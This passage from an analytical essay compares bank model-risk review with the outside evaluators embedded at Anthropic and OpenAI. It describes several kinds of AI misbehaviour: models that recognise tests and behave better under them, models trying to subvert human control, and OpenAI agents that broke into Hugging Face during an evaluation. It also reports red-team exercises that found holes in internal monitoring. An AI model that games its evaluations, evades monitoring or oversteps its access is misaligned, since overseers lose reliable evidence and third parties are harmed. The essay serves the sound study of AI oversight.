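That calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. If both systems use the same foundation model, they may misread the same bank statements in the same way. Suppose six of the ten errors come from a shared misreading. The reviewer misses all six and catches 90% of the other four, so it finds 36% of the errors. This is still far better than a random sample, but managers may believe the 90% figure and think one error a month is getting through when more than six are.

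Using a different vendor's model for the reviewer should help, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the two may still miss some of the same errors. The bank can measure this by planting disputes with many kinds of known errors and recording which ones both systems miss. People should also keep reading a random sample of the cases the AI reviewer passed, although reading 200 a month would give them only a 12% chance of finding one of the six remaining errors.

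Independence also depends on who controls the AI reviewer, because the managers who choose its instructions and alarm level may have bonuses to protect. They could also exploit the variation in its answers. If an AI validator rejects a flawed design document 70% of the time, developers who may resubmit it unchanged have an 83% chance of at least one approval in five attempts. Loan officers in the study by Berg and colleagues did much the same when they re-entered applications until the rating system accepted them. A bank can prevent this by recording every attempt and giving control of the reviewer to people outside the business line.

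An AI reviewer's competence is easier to test than a person's, because it can be tested on thousands of planted errors without getting tired or learning which ones are fake. Giving it influence is harder. The warnings at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank were clear enough without AI, but they didn't have enough influence. An AI reviewer can flag a dispute or even block it, but a person has to decide that the agent needs changing and then persuade the managers who rely on it.

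### Whether the existing principles are enough

Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have tools they can use now. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for retail banks, took a similar view before the exclusion. In October 2025 it told the White House that the 2011 model guidance and the agencies' guidance on vendors should apply to both banks and nonbanks as they adopt AI. The association may have proposed this partly because it would have burdened its members' competitors. But it probably would not have recommended extending the framework if its own members had found it unworkable for AI.

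Critics say the framework assumes a model that only estimates. One, writing in American Banker, argued that all of a bank's control functions, from procurement to audit, must adapt to machines that act without being asked. The critic's test is whether a bank can name the person, rather than the committee, accountable for each agent in its critical processes. According to Shaping Tomorrow, firms at the Bank of England's meetings in late 2025 went further, saying that agents call into question the idea of a human in the loop. They wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

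Critics overstate how new it is for banks to let software act on its own. Banks have long let software block suspicious card payments and approve small loans with no employee involved, and reviewers have validated the models behind those decisions. But in those systems the bank decides beforehand what will happen at each score, and reviewers can list every possible action. An agent that can write its own messages and use several of the bank's systems can take far more actions, including some that nobody thought to test.

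The principles about people apply to agents almost unchanged. An agent needs a reviewer with the incentive, competence and influence to challenge it, and a bank can require that without knowing how the technology will develop. The principles about estimates apply less well, because back-tests require observed outcomes and people need time to override a model's output. Banks can partly compensate with fixed test cases, delays and a short list of permitted actions. Each of these makes the agent slower or less useful, so the managers who bought it to save money will have reasons to resist. The federal agencies have so far set no requirement that reviewers could cite in response.

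## Outside reviewers at AI developers compared with bank model reviewers

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which build large language models, voluntarily invited outside reviewers to work on their premises. Both had already signed a White House accord in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic compared its reviewers to resident bank examiners, the government staff who work full-time inside a large bank.

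### What the reviewers may see and publish

Anthropic's reviewers come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They have access much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six reviewers use company equipment and workspace. Under earlier terms, Anthropic could veto what METR wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under those terms when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's own report, though Anthropic redacted nothing.

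OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a narrower job for each. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behavior. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

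Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* has the fullest account of OpenAI's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's | A few models, selected tests and records |
| Funding | No cash from AI companies, but free use of their models | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but may not publish results on internal-only models |
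| Redaction | Anthropic may remove some non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
| Power to delay or stop a release | None announced | None in the published terms |

In both cases the reviewers may tell readers whether redactions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publishing a report, but the assessors have no power to hold back a model's release.

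Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz also quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that the company skipped a test, for example, Apollo can investigate but cannot yet publish the claim.

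### Validators, auditors and examiners

At a bank, validators test a model, internal auditors check whether the validators and others did their jobs, and government examiners check the bank. Outside reviewers at AI developers do part of the work of all three.

Outside reviewers at AI developers resemble a bank's model validators when they run their own tests. But validators normally have to approve a model before the business uses it, and METR, an outside reviewer, has no such authority at Anthropic.

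Transluce's task is closer to internal audit, because it will assess OpenAI's tests more than the models themselves. Its unredacted findings will go to an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, much as a bank's auditors report to its directors. Unlike internal auditors, who can look across the whole bank year after year, Transluce needs OpenAI's permission to see anything beyond the agreed material, and the pilot ends after six weeks.

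Outside reviewers at AI developers resemble bank examiners mostly in that both come from outside and work in the company's offices. A bank must let examiners in and cannot choose or dismiss them. OpenAI, by contrast, approves each Transluce employee, though it screens only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) points out that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Changes in 2026 limited what US examiners can do about poor model risk management, but banks must still let them in.

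Unlike bank examiners, outside AI reviewers such as METR can publish their findings while there is still time to act on them. Supervisors keep most findings on individual banks confidential, so depositors learned of the many unresolved findings at Silicon Valley Bank only after it failed.

### Whether the reviewers have reason to object

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it. METR accepts tokens, the units in which AI companies sell model use, and Gyges estimates that these are worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a company would probably have to decline to audit it.

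These are good reasons not to call METR an examiner, but it looks fairly independent compared with a bank's validators, who draw their whole salary from the bank whose models they judge. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it probably does not need free tokens to survive, but it does need access to models. A company may not invite back a reviewer who embarrasses it, and few other companies have the most advanced models, which METR exists to study.

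The 2011 guidance told banks to judge reviewers' independence by what they do, and METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI might speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

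METR could also compare the public report with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's wording was defensible, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers of the public version could not tell how close the estimate was to 2 unless someone with inside access told them.

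Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz compares its work to that of a contractor and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion, which Goodfire turned down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but a company that might later be sold has a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

### Competence when the system outperforms its reviewer

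A loan officer who looks into an applicant's file can often see why a scorecard misjudged the applicant. Outside reviewers of AI models are losing that kind of advantage. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved, and METR could not establish the limit. When a system passes a test's hardest questions, the test cannot show how much more the system can do. METR relied instead on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic, and judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

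By November the problem had grown. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Reviewers who cannot follow a system's work may assume the work is right because the system is more capable than they are. JPMorgan's reviewers made a similar mistake with a spreadsheet when they skipped a comparison because the new model was more sophisticated.

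A reviewer can sometimes find faults in how a company controls an AI system without outperforming the system. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March, with similar results. These exercises show that outsiders can find faults that insiders missed, but they don't rule out further faults that a more capable AI system could find.

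Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove, so that reviewers don't have to judge everything at once. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies do not yet make standardized claims of this kind, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Bank validators agree on what counts as a default, even though they argue about the right threshold for a stability index.

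Six people also cannot examine much. METR has about 35 employees in total, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. The largest banks in RMA's survey averaged over 100 validators each.

### Systems that may recognize a test

Unlike a scorecard, which works the same way whether or not anyone is validating it, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and saw a risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed.

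Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, reviewers should expect

1,000 × 10% × 2% = 2 failures

instead of 20. There is even a 14% chance that they will see none at all. More tests of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Records of ordinary use are better evidence, which is a good reason to put reviewers inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the worst risks arise while developers are still training a model or using it internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that a test of the finished model shortly before release could not have caught this, because the problem began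 much earlier.

### Fewer outcomes, less time and no capital

Banks can eventually compare a scorecard with thousands of repaid and defaulted loans. METR had much weaker evidence for Claude Opus 4.6. It concluded that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. Even a model that caused one major incident a year on average would have a 91% chance of going five weeks without one.

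AI developers also replace their models quickly. METR published its view on Anthropic's mid-July models on November 5, just over 16 weeks later. By then it had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A bank that discovers after a year that its scorecard is wrong is usually still using it, so the finding is useful. An AI developer may receive a finding about a model it has already replaced, and it is unclear how much of that finding applies to the new model.

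A bank can also cover losses from its mistakes out of earnings and capital, as JPMorgan did in 2012. An AI developer could set money aside to compensate a company hacked by the developer's agents, but money would not undo a catastrophe. Reviews at AI developers therefore have to catch problems before the damage occurs, when reviewers have less evidence than a bank's validators usually do.

### Publication as a source of influence

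Because the reviewers have no vote, most of their influence comes from what they publish. Apollo acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little effect on decisions.

METR's first major report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the value and limits of publishing. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic broadly agreed. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

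A UK House of Commons committee asked for the full text. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish business, refused but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's request is close to how bank supervision already works. Banks show examiners their most sensitive records because examiners keep them secret, so protecting a trade secret does not require hiding it from the government. Publishing conclusions without the evidence is still useful, but the public must then trust METR's judgment, and Gyges has given reasons why some people will not.

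### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would give the government a much larger role. The leading developers would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and host evaluators, and the government could block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

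The evaluators would then give evidence to an authority that could act on it. Similarly, a European bank must persuade its supervisor before it can use its own credit model to set capital. But the proposed wait may be too short for thorough review, because even 90 days would have run out before METR published its view on the mid-July models.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. The worry has some merit. If compliance takes 20 people, that is 1% of the staff of a company with 2,000 employees but 40% of a start-up with 50. Limiting the law to the leading developers would spare most small firms, though a newcomer would have to comply in full just as it caught up.

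The wait would also slow Anthropic, which somewhat weakens the charge. A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still make the public safer. Regulatory capture seems more likely if the law lets developers pick their own evaluators and the government relies on what those evaluators report. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by having a public body choose the evaluators and giving that body's staff the right to see the evidence.

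### Bank practices that AI developers can use now

Some bank practices don't require loan outcomes or a reviewer smarter than the system. Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to write and test code for its next model.

The developer can begin with a written scope of use for an AI agent. For instance, the scope might allow the agent to edit research code but not to connect to the internet or change the software that monitors it. Any wider use needs a new review, as it would for a bank's scorecard. Reviewers can compare the agent's actual permissions with the written scope in an afternoon.

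Staff will sometimes have good reasons to depart from the scope. An engineer who gives the agent internet access for two hours should log the reason, who approved it and when the access ends. If 40 of the 50 departures in a month come from one team, reviewers can start with that team, even if every reason sounds sensible. The log should also include releases that went ahead despite a failed test. Transluce is applying this idea to its own work and will report which of its access requests OpenAI declined.

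The developer should also name one person who can stop the agent immediately and without a meeting, and whose bonus does not depend on the release date. An agent that takes 200 actions a minute would take another 6,000 if employees spent half an hour finding someone with the authority to stop it. The named person needs a fallback to switch to, such as an earlier model, and the developer can rehearse the switch to see how long it takes.

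Reviewers also need a way to escalate their concerns if that person refuses to act. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends clear escalation routes, continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's assessors can already take some disputes to the board's safety committee, though Transluce's terms mention disagreements over access, redactions and other working conditions and don't mention demands to stop a model.
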